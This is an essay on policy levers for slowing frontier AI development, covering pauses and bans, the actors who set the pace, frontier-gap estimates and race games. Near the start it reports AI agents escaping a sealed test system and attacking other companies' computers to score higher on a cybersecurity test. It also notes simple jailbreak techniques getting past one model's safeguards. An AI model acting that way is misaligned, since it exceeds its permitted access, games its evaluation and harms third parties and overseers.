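# Levers for slowing risky AI development: policy, public awareness and targeted persuasion

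## What slowing AI means and how it could come about

Slowing AI means lowering the rate at which companies make their AI systems more capable, or requiring that a system pass safety checks before its maker goes further. Most proposals concern only a few frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The four biggest are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Chinese companies compete with them, often through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. To make a new model, a developer first pretrains it on an enormous amount of text and other data so that it learns to predict what comes next, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training and running models takes compute, meaning chips and computing time. Few organisations can afford enough compute to work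 at the frontier, so slowing it would not require policing every programmer in the world.

Those who want a slowdown mostly fear loss of control and catastrophic misuse. In the first, an AI system pursues goals that nobody gave it and its makers cannot stop it. In the second, someone uses a model to launch a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Loss of control was largely theoretical until recently. Then, on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test system, gotten online and attacked other companies' computers, including those of Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within six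 to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its makers' intentions could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The case for slowing AI rests on what people would do with the time gained. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), were more concerned with institutions. They imagined the events of the last century happening ten times faster, in which case the Cuban missile crisis would have ended in 31 hours and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If AI takes over much of research, technology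 might speed up like that, but legislatures and human brains would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should prepare early. Their argument could support slowing AI, but they don't endorse slowing it, and they decline to argue that fast progress would be worse than the ordinary kind.

### Slowdown, pause and ban

The phrase "slow down AI" covers several different proposals. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) distinguishes three. Progress could slow in general, as it would if funding for AI declined. Effort could shift away from work that leads fairly directly to risky outcomes, for instance if worry about very large models moved people and money to other projects. Or researchers could halt whole categories of work until they were strongly confident of its safety, which for some systems might mean never resuming. These proposals would affect different people.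 A general funding cut would slow work on a hospital's image-reading software as much as work on an autonomous hacking agent. A shift of effort might leave the total amount of AI research unchanged. A halt would spare everything outside the chosen category, so its effects would depend heavily on how that category was defined.

A slowdown is a lower rate of capability progress, whether it comes from less investment, a shift to safer work, or checks that developers must pass first. A pause is a narrower measure that temporarily halts a defined kind of AI development, with a stated condition for resuming. A ban prohibits a defined kind of AI system and has no set end date. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines a ban and a pause. It would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence,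 and would halt other advanced development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place.

Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar define it more broadly, to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that people could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban using their definition could cover models that a stricter one would exclude.

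A pause and a slowdown can also differ only in degree. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains a proposal under which the government would make developers spend a minimum share of their compute on running finished models for outside customers. A share of 100 percent would be a pause, because it would leave no compute for training. A share of 70 percent, with another 25 percent going to safety research that the company must publish, would be a slowdown, because developers would keep 5 percent for making models more capable. The group, which forecasts AI development, uses "pacing the frontier" for any measure that moderates when AI above a given capability arrives in a given jurisdiction. Amodei uses "pacing" more narrowly, to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models while outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His definition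 excludes halting training or technical progress.

### The case for buying time and the case against it

Much of the dispute over slowing AI depends on whether the risk is fixed or can be reduced. One objection Grace had heard was that slowing is futile, since "you'll probably just die a few years later". That would be right if the technology carried a fixed probability of disaster, because delay would then change only the date. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of rolling "grim cosmic dice". He argues that how likely people are to lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. All of these take time, and competition gives companies a reason to skimp on them.

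Grace adds that societies hold back valuable technologies over safety or ethics more often than people assume. Her examples include human cloning, nuclear energy, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection. She writes that the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is good evidence both that a society can hold back a technology with large benefits and that doing so can cause serious harm.

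The most direct argument against slowing AI is that it delays the benefits. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay means deaths that faster development would have prevented. Grace observes that getting such benefits slightly later is fine for future generations but might not be for people alive now. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk, how much of it a year of delay removes, and how much weight one gives to future generations. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. At that level of risk, even a modest reduction could justify a substantial delay, but hardly any delay would be worthwhile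 if the risk were near zero.

Another objection is that safety research goes best on advanced models, so slowing early wastes time. Amodei writes that slowing in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models give researchers much more to study. The AI Futures Project also wants most of the delay to come late, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can themselves help with alignment. The objection is therefore about when to slow, not whether to. But slowing late is hard in practice, because anyone who plans to continue until just short of the dangerous point has to recognise it before reaching it and already have the means to stop.

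Some people doubt the danger. President Trump has said that "very negative forces" are raising exaggerated concerns, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported in September 2026. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traces much of the sincere disagreement to different expectations about how fast capabilities will advance. Someone who expects gradual progress sees only drawbacks in a slowdown. One idea from the AI Futures Project, which might suit both sides, is to let developers use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Sceptics have less reason to object to this rule because it would have little effect unless AI is about to start improving itself rapidly, in which case it would slow development a lot.

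Two further objections concern side effects, and neither depends on doubting the risk. A slowdown in one place may give the lead to less careful rivals, above all in China. A pause may also build up a compute overhang, a stock of computing power and methods that allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. The events of 2026 have weakened the claims that the danger is imaginary and that it is too early to study it, but not the objections about rivals and delayed cures.

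### From near-taboo to national politics

Before 2022, even people who feared extinction from AI seldom discussed slowing it. Grace described a "quasi-taboo" and suggested some reasons for it: the idea made people think of sabotage or terrorism, and many in AI safety had friends at AI companies whom they did not want to treat as opponents.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, is dated March 22 and has gathered 31,810 signatures. It called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety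 protocols, which outside experts would audit. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested measuring "more powerful" by the amount of computation in a training run. As a precedent it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed to prohibit some and wrote rules for the rest. It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than that. A six-month pause would therefore have fallen short of its main purpose unless it led to something more, and in any case the companies went on training.

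Three years later the idea had become a central political issue. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, Axios reported. In July 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By mid-September the heads of the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, and the Sanders and Casar bill followed later that month. The White House took a different approach. Leading companies signed a voluntary accord there, whose terms Basu (2026) summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, independent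 audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### From a briefing to a delayed training run

A lever is an action by which someone can change the pace of AI development. Some levers act on development directly, as when a company postpones a training run, a legislature forbids it, or a government or chip seller withholds the compute. Few people can use these levers. Everyone else has to influence those who can, for example through a public campaign or a briefing. Grace ended her list of ways to slow AI with the same point, that scientists, funders, legislators and labs would be making the choices, so others could talk to them or help them act.

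The second kind of lever is cheaper and open to far more people, but it needs a chain of other people's decisions to have any effect. Suppose an advocate wants a law that delays risky training runs:

1. The advocate briefs a senator, who comes to believe that loss of control is a serious possibility.
2. The senator spends time and political capital on it, by sponsoring a bill for a pause.
3. Congress passes the bill and the president signs it.
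4. A regulator writes the rules and can detect a company that breaks them.
5. A developer that had planned to start training in March has to wait for approval and starts in June.

If each of the five steps had an even chance, all five would succeed about one time in thirty-two. These odds are invented, and real ones would vary from step to step, but because the chances multiply, a senator's sincere agreement at step one is weak evidence that AI will slow down. Political institutions also move slowly compared with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello, and notes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

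A bill can also have an effect without passing, if companies restrain themselves to head it off. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Voluntary restraint would skip steps three and four, and it would leave the companies to decide how much restraint was enough.

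The last step has already happened once without a law requiring it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the main reasons were to secure the model's weights, its trained parameters, against theft and to improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

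Anyone hoping to bring about more such delays needs to know an action's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. In his account, Amodei does not attribute the six-week delay to a briefing, a campaign or a pending bill, though any of them may have contributed. A six-week delay at one company is also not a six-week delay for the field. If a rival was about to release an equally capable model anyway, the frontier advanced at nearly the same speed, and Anthropic mainly gave up some of its lead.

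## The actors whose decisions set the pace

Amodei could postpone Anthropic's training run, but he had no say in what OpenAI or Google trained during those six weeks. Everyone with some control over the pace of AI has this problem. A company, agency or parliament makes only some of the decisions and depends on other people for the rest, and someone else may do what it refuses to do.

*Slowing AI* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) listed the levers that two of these actors held. The US government could impose a moratorium, set standards, control exports, track compute, keep research secret, make companies liable for misuse, change visa rules, or take over the companies. AI companies could pause risky work, coordinate with each other, publish less and regulate themselves. Stein-Perlman called the post underdeveloped, but governments and companies have since used several of the levers it lists. British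 and American government institutes now test frontier models. Anthropic has delayed a training run and held back a finished model. US officials have used export controls, which in 2023 meant controls on chips, against an AI model. The table updates the lists and adds the actors they left out.

| Actor | Decision it controls | Fastest it can act | Whom it must persuade | Who takes its place if it abstains |
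|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Whether to start a training run or release a model | Days | Board, investors, senior staff | A rival company |
| Technical staff | Whether to do the work | A day for one person, weeks or more for a group | Colleagues, then management | New hires and AI systems |
| Boards and investors | Who runs the company and how much it can spend | Days for a board, the next funding round for investors | Fellow directors and shareholders | Other investors |
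| Chip makers and cloud providers | Who gets compute | The next order or contract | Their own shareholders | Competing suppliers, smugglers |
| US executive | Export licences, testing, enforcement | Days, under existing powers | The president and agency heads, later the courts | Congress, US states, other governments |
| Legislatures | Binding law, budgets, liability | Months to years | A majority and, in the US, normally the president | The executive, or legislatures elsewhere |
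| China and other states | What companies on their territory may train, release or export | Days to years | Party leaders in China, cabinets and parliaments elsewhere | Any state with enough compute |
| The public | Votes and purchases | The next election, or sooner for a boycott | Each other | Organised interest groups |

### Inside the companies

Company leaders hold the most direct lever, since an order not to start a training run takes effect the same day, but they can give that order only to their own company. An agreement with rivals to hold back products might break competition law, which is why Stein-Perlman counted "antitrust (or its absence)" among the government's levers. Leaders also need investors to keep funding them. Research costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group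 that tracks AI progress. An investor who thinks a cautious company is falling behind can invest in a less cautious one instead.

A board can dismiss a company's leader quickly, but it may be unable to uphold that decision. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A board that wanted to slow AI development against the wishes of both staff and investors could expect similar resistance.

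The staff had that much power because they acted together. When one researcher resigns, OpenAI and Anthropic can usually fill the vacancy, since they pay even junior research scientists around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the researcher joins a competitor, the main effect may be to spread what the first company knows. A resignation can still draw attention. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, left the industry in September 2026 accusing them of "gambling with our lives", and Amodei published his call for a slower pace a few days later, The Times of Israel reported. The timing alone does not show that Coxon changed Amodei's mind. Staff may be losing leverage as AI systems take over more of the work, because a walkout would stop less of it.

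### Suppliers of compute

Chip makers and cloud providers could slow every developer at once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months. At that rate, roughly half of all AI computing capacity is less than nine months old. If deliveries stopped today, the world would have about half as much compute in nine months as it otherwise would. Developers could still train on the chips they already own, though.

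Suppliers have little reason to do this unprompted. A chip maker that turns away a customer loses the sale to a competitor, and Google has its own chips, produced by Broadcom. Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments of those chips in a single quarter of 2026. Stein-Perlman also suggested that people who wanted a slowdown could buy up compute to raise its price. This is less practical now that frontier companies are moving to data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Suppliers matter mainly because governments can give them orders and there are few enough of them to monitor.

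### Governments and the public

The US executive can act almost as fast as a company when it already has the legal power. In June 2026, an export restriction temporarily took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market without Congress passing a new law. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, called this an "effective banning". The case supports Stein-Perlman's remark that people in AI safety tend to assume government action means persuading politicians when "technocrats could largely suffice". But the technocrats need a statute to work from, and a president who disagrees can overrule them.

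The Chinese company Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, while people were still absorbing the news, and Lambert thought the company was taking advantage of the moment. The model filled the gap in the market better than it matched the capabilities of frontier models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. An export restriction also doesn't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* pointed out that once the weights are public, no company can enforce a safeguard on them and no government can recall every copy.

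Agencies can be slow even in an emergency, when everyone is trying to hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recounts that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. An AI regulator with similar rules could take a month to respond to a dangerous model, and the company could finish training it in that time.

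Legislatures are slower still, but unlike an executive, they can create new powers and fund the people who use them. A law also stays in force when a company replaces its chief executive or a president changes his mind. If Congress does nothing, a US state can pass laws covering companies that do business there.

Outside the United States, the government with the most influence on the pace is China's, because most of the companies just behind the leaders are Chinese. It may have a precedent to build on. In August 2026 Z.ai put off publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given such a reason. Grace also argued that if the United States would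 slow down but for the fear that China would race ahead, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Some smaller states hold parts of the chip supply chain. In the Netherlands, for example, ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips.

Through its votes and purchases, the public can make it easier or harder to stop a training run, though it cannot stop one itself. Grace expected broad condemnation of AI progress to "trickle into" people's choice of jobs, company policies and national laws. She also noted that opinion can change very fast when evidence accumulates, as it did with covid in February 2020. However, elections happen every two years at best, while companies now release new frontier models every few months.

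### If one leading company stopped

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a more capable model on March 1, 2027, but decides instead to stop advancing altogether. If the next company is three months behind and carries on as before, the world gets that capability three months late. The rival then sets the pace, and because of this replacement problem, the delay is three months whether Anthropic stops for two years or for good.

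Anthropic's closest rivals are other American companies with closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23, 2026). On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Epoch AI had found earlier in the year that an eight-point gap corresponded to a lag of about four months, so Anthropic's five-point lead might be worth two and a half months. On that estimate, a rival would match the cancelled model by the middle of May. If the October tie is a better guide, a rival would match it in March, and the cancellation would have gained almost no time.

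If the other leading closed developers stopped too, the makers of open-weight models would be the next to reach the cancelled model's level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of progress. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Moonshot's gap held, it would reach the cancelled model's level around the beginning of June.

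The wait would be longer for hacking ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated for Epoch AI in October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. At that lag, an open-weight model with the cancelled model's hacking skills would arrive in September 2027. The extra three or four months could help someone trying to secure a power grid a great deal.

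Something like this has already happened with the release of a model, if not with its training. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". In the meantime, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Their head start lasted about as long as the gap figures would suggest.

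The replacement also had weaker safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and none of them worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, which may be a reason to discount this result somewhat. Epoch AI's researchers, who do not sell models, got GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart and colleagues reported. A company deciding whether to stop has to consider who will reach the same capabilities next, as well as when.

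### Why the delay could be longer or shorter than the gap

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post, separates two meanings of "gap". The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. Published figures nearly always give the backward-looking one, because anyone can look it up, while the other is a forecast. The delay gained by stopping depends on the forward-looking gap.

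Even the backward-looking gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's September model when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, only because 29 more days had passed. A follower falls another day behind each day between releases, then catches up all at once. Moonshot had also been selling access to Kimi since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so Moonshot, Anthropic's closest rival in Raschka's comparison, had matched the September model in 52 days, not 64. The replacement problem depends more on when another company has the capability than on when everyone can download it.

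The choice of test makes a larger difference. On a different index from the one Raschka used, Willison found Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-6 Astra at launch and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. This suggests that some developers look closer to the frontier than they are because they train for the tests. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The gap may be closing in cybersecurity, where *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured it at 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.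 Three months is a reasonable estimate for general capability now, but I would not base a policy on the gap staying that size.

These comparisons also cover only models that companies have released. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the leaders' real lead could be longer.

The gap could also understate the delay because followers learn from leaders. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers gossip, change jobs, and reconstruct methods from public information. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies followed within months, some with several times less training compute. Followers can also train on a leading model's answers,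 which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are short of compute and have stayed close partly by distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but Epoch AI also thought distillation was the best explanation for how companies with little compute keep up. Epoch AI guessed that distillation makes their compute go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not close it.

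A follower that depends on copying the leaders will slow down when they stop. It can catch up to where they stopped in three months, but then it has to find the next advance itself, with perhaps a tenth of the compute. If all the leading companies stopped together, they could therefore delay progress by much more than three months. The effect would be far weaker if Anthropic stopped alone, because OpenAI and Google have the compute and researchers to continue, and the followers could copy them instead. OpenAI and Google might even speed up if they hired Anthropic's researchers and won its customers.

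To slow both itself and its imitators, a company would have to stop training new models and also stop selling its best one. If it only stopped training, followers could keep distilling its best model until they caught up. If it kept training but withheld the results, followers couldn't copy the new models' answers, but the company's own capabilities would keep advancing out of public view.

### How few people would have to agree

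Grace guessed in 2022, without much evidence by her own account, that convincing "the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs" to treat AI risk as a massive priority would produce "a decent slow-down". The standard objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He had already written that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world "a year(?) later". In another essay he estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

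Grace quotes both passages in a footnote. They contradict her less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky imagined two companies backing off, while a list of ten would presumably have included Facebook's. A year's delay might also count as decent. Grace points out that one year gives the world eight billion extra person-years, only a tiny part of which has to go to something useful, and that politics and public opinion can shift enough in a year to win another. She also doubts that a delay would be so short, since regulation and public distaste have often held technologies back for much longer. Yudkowsky answers that delay only moves the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. They disagree partly about how many capable developers remain outside the group that agrees, and partly about whether anyone would use the time well.

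The first of these is easier to check now than in 2022. A list of ten today might contain the four biggest American developers, along with Meta, Amazon, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists recent models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta among those that Moonshot's had just overtaken, so several companies are close behind the leading open-weight developer. Convincing only the first four would leave Moonshot about three months behind them. Convincing all ten would do more, but it would require persuading executives in two rival countries and would still leave out companies such as Alibaba and MiniMax.

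Agreement among leaders has so far not led to much restraint. Eight weeks after the heads of the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored above Epoch AI's existing trend. Development was probably well under way by September, so the release is only weak evidence against Grace's guess. But it does suggest that a leader can sincerely favour slowing down and still release the next model on schedule.

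Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Two governments therefore have jurisdiction over roughly four-fifths of it, and a few dozen officials in each could probably draft and enforce limits on large training runs if their leaders told them to. Those leaders would have to keep supporting the limits for years, despite pressure from companies, investors and their own armed forces. A developer elsewhere could try to take the lead, but it would have only a share of the remaining 18 percent.

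## Why developers race and what a change of belief can do

The head of an AI company can sincerely want a slower pace and still order the next training run. The usual reasoning is that a company that stops gives up profits and influence but barely reduces the danger, because another company will take its place and may be less careful. Building the dangerous system first, and building it well, then looks like the responsible choice. Amodei gives a version of this argument when he writes that holding back either deprives people of AI's benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) also describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone.

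Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits this pressure into two parts. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning the market. It also considers only its own losses from a catastrophe that would wipe out its competitors too. In Gan's example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule binding all three would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 4 percent. Gan attributes about two-thirds of the difference in risk to the contest for the market. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose that speed. The model therefore illustrates how much a common rule could achieve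 if companies race, but it is not evidence that they do. In the model, a company that slows alone achieves little, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

### Three games

Grace questioned whether having rivals makes building the best choice. She compared three games in which two players each decide whether to build. In the arms race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds when the other doesn't takes all ten of the other's units. In the suicide race, both players lose their ten units if anyone builds. The mixed game has an even chance of disaster if anyone builds, and otherwise follows the rules of the arms race. The table shows player A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image. The last column extends the mixed game to any probability of disaster, p.

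| | Arms race | Suicide race | Mixed game | Probability p of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 9 | −11 | −1 | 9 − 20p |
| Only B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 | −1 − 10p |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by building, whether or not the other builds, although both would prefer that neither did. If B abstains, A gets 9 by building and 0 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −10 by abstaining. Both therefore build and get −1 each, when they could have had 0. In the suicide race, building makes A worse off whatever B does, so nobody who understands the rules builds. Grace explained the difference in a 2023 article for Time, writing that with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". In the mixed game, A does best by building if B builds and abstaining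 if B abstains.

The same rules give the general case for any probability of disaster p. A player who builds alone gets 9 without a disaster and −11 with one, an average of 9(1 − p) − 11p, or 9 − 20p. That beats the 0 from joint restraint only if p is below 0.45. If both build, each gets −1 without a disaster and −11 with one, an average of −1 − 10p. That beats the −10 from abstaining while the other builds only if p is below 0.9. So whatever the other does, each player builds if p is below 0.45 and abstains if it is above 0.9. Between those values they are in a coordination game, where each prefers restraint if and only if it expects restraint from the other. Joint building and joint restraint are then both equilibria, since neither player gains by changing course alone, but both players prefer joint restraint.

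Grace says she made up the payoffs, so 45 and 90 percent are not estimates of how worried anyone has to be. Her numbers make extinction exactly as bad for a player as losing everything to a rival, though most people would consider it far worse. If disaster meant losing 100 units instead of 10, building alone would return 9 − 110p, and joint restraint would become possible at a disaster probability of about 8 percent. A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates the threshold for a similar game. It is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so which side of the threshold they fall on depends heavily on how bad they think disaster would be compared with how good winning would be.

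The pattern is more robust than the specific numbers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances in the background. They also found that firms always race when risk is low, that racing and restraint are both stable at intermediate risk, and that permanent racing is no longer stable when risk is high. Faster progress in safety research made restraint easier to sustain.

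A worse disaster lowers the 0.45 threshold but leaves the 0.9 threshold unchanged. If B is going to build anyway, A can't prevent the disaster. By building too, A gives up one unit to avoid losing ten to B if everyone survives, which is worthwhile as long as 10(1 − p) is greater than 1, meaning p is below 0.9. A suffers the disaster either way, so its size doesn't affect A's choice. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect" and concludes that once a winner-takes-all race is under way, neither the prospect of extinction nor smaller disasters that serve as warnings will restrain it.

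Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. The results are compatible because the RAND model covers players who have yet to decide whether to race, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. Fear of disaster can therefore make an agreement possible, but it has almost no effect on a company that is sure its rivals won't stop. Anthropic's six-week training delay suggests that a company may accept some disadvantage even while its rivals continue, though six weeks is a small sacrifice.

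Companies may be racing even if racing is not in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If some developers are wrong about whether AI will benefit or harm them, better information could slow them down even if the actual payoffs stayed the same.

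### When developers disagree about the danger

Real developers have different estimates of p, the probability of disaster. Suppose A puts it at 0.6 and B at 0.2, with Grace's payoffs. If A abstains, B expects 5 from building and 0 from abstaining. If A builds, B expects −3 from building and −10 from abstaining. B therefore builds whatever A does. A would gladly abstain if B did, but A knows that B will build, so A builds too, expecting −7 instead of the −10 from abstaining.

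Suppose an advocate persuades A that the probability is 0.8. A then expects −9 from building and −10 from holding back, so A still builds. If the advocate instead raises B's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, B expects −1 from building alone, which is worse than the 0 from joint restraint. Joint restraint becomes possible, although joint building also remains an equilibrium. Raising B's estimate only to 0.4 would not be enough to make joint restraint possible. Pushing A's estimate above 0.9 would make A drop out and leave B to build alone, which in these games is as dangerous as both building.

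An advocate who wants a slowdown should therefore focus mainly on the least worried developers that could take the others' place. Another meeting with people who already agree is easier to arrange but may change nothing. Sceptics are harder to persuade, and a sceptic who becomes more worried but stays below the threshold will behave as before. If several capable developers are below the threshold, persuading one of them is not enough.

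Once both sides are above the lower threshold, more worry does help, because each side needs less trust in the other to abstain. Suppose A thinks B will abstain with probability q. Abstaining returns −10(1 − q) on average, and building returns q(9 − 20p) + (1 − q)(−1 − 10p). Abstaining is better when q is greater than 0.9/p − 1. At a p of 0.5, A has to be more than 80 percent confident that B will abstain. The threshold falls to 50 percent at a p of 0.6 and about 13 percent at 0.8. Raising A's estimate of p from 0.6 to 0.8 was useless while B was unconcerned, but it helps once B is worried too.

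### From private worry to common knowledge

Suppose B's leaders raise their estimate from 0.2 to 0.5 and tell nobody. A still thinks B's estimate is 0.2, expects B to build, and builds. B foresees this and builds too. Now suppose A learns that B's estimate has changed, but B doesn't realise that A knows. B still expects A to build, so B builds. A foresees this and also builds, even though both would now prefer joint restraint.

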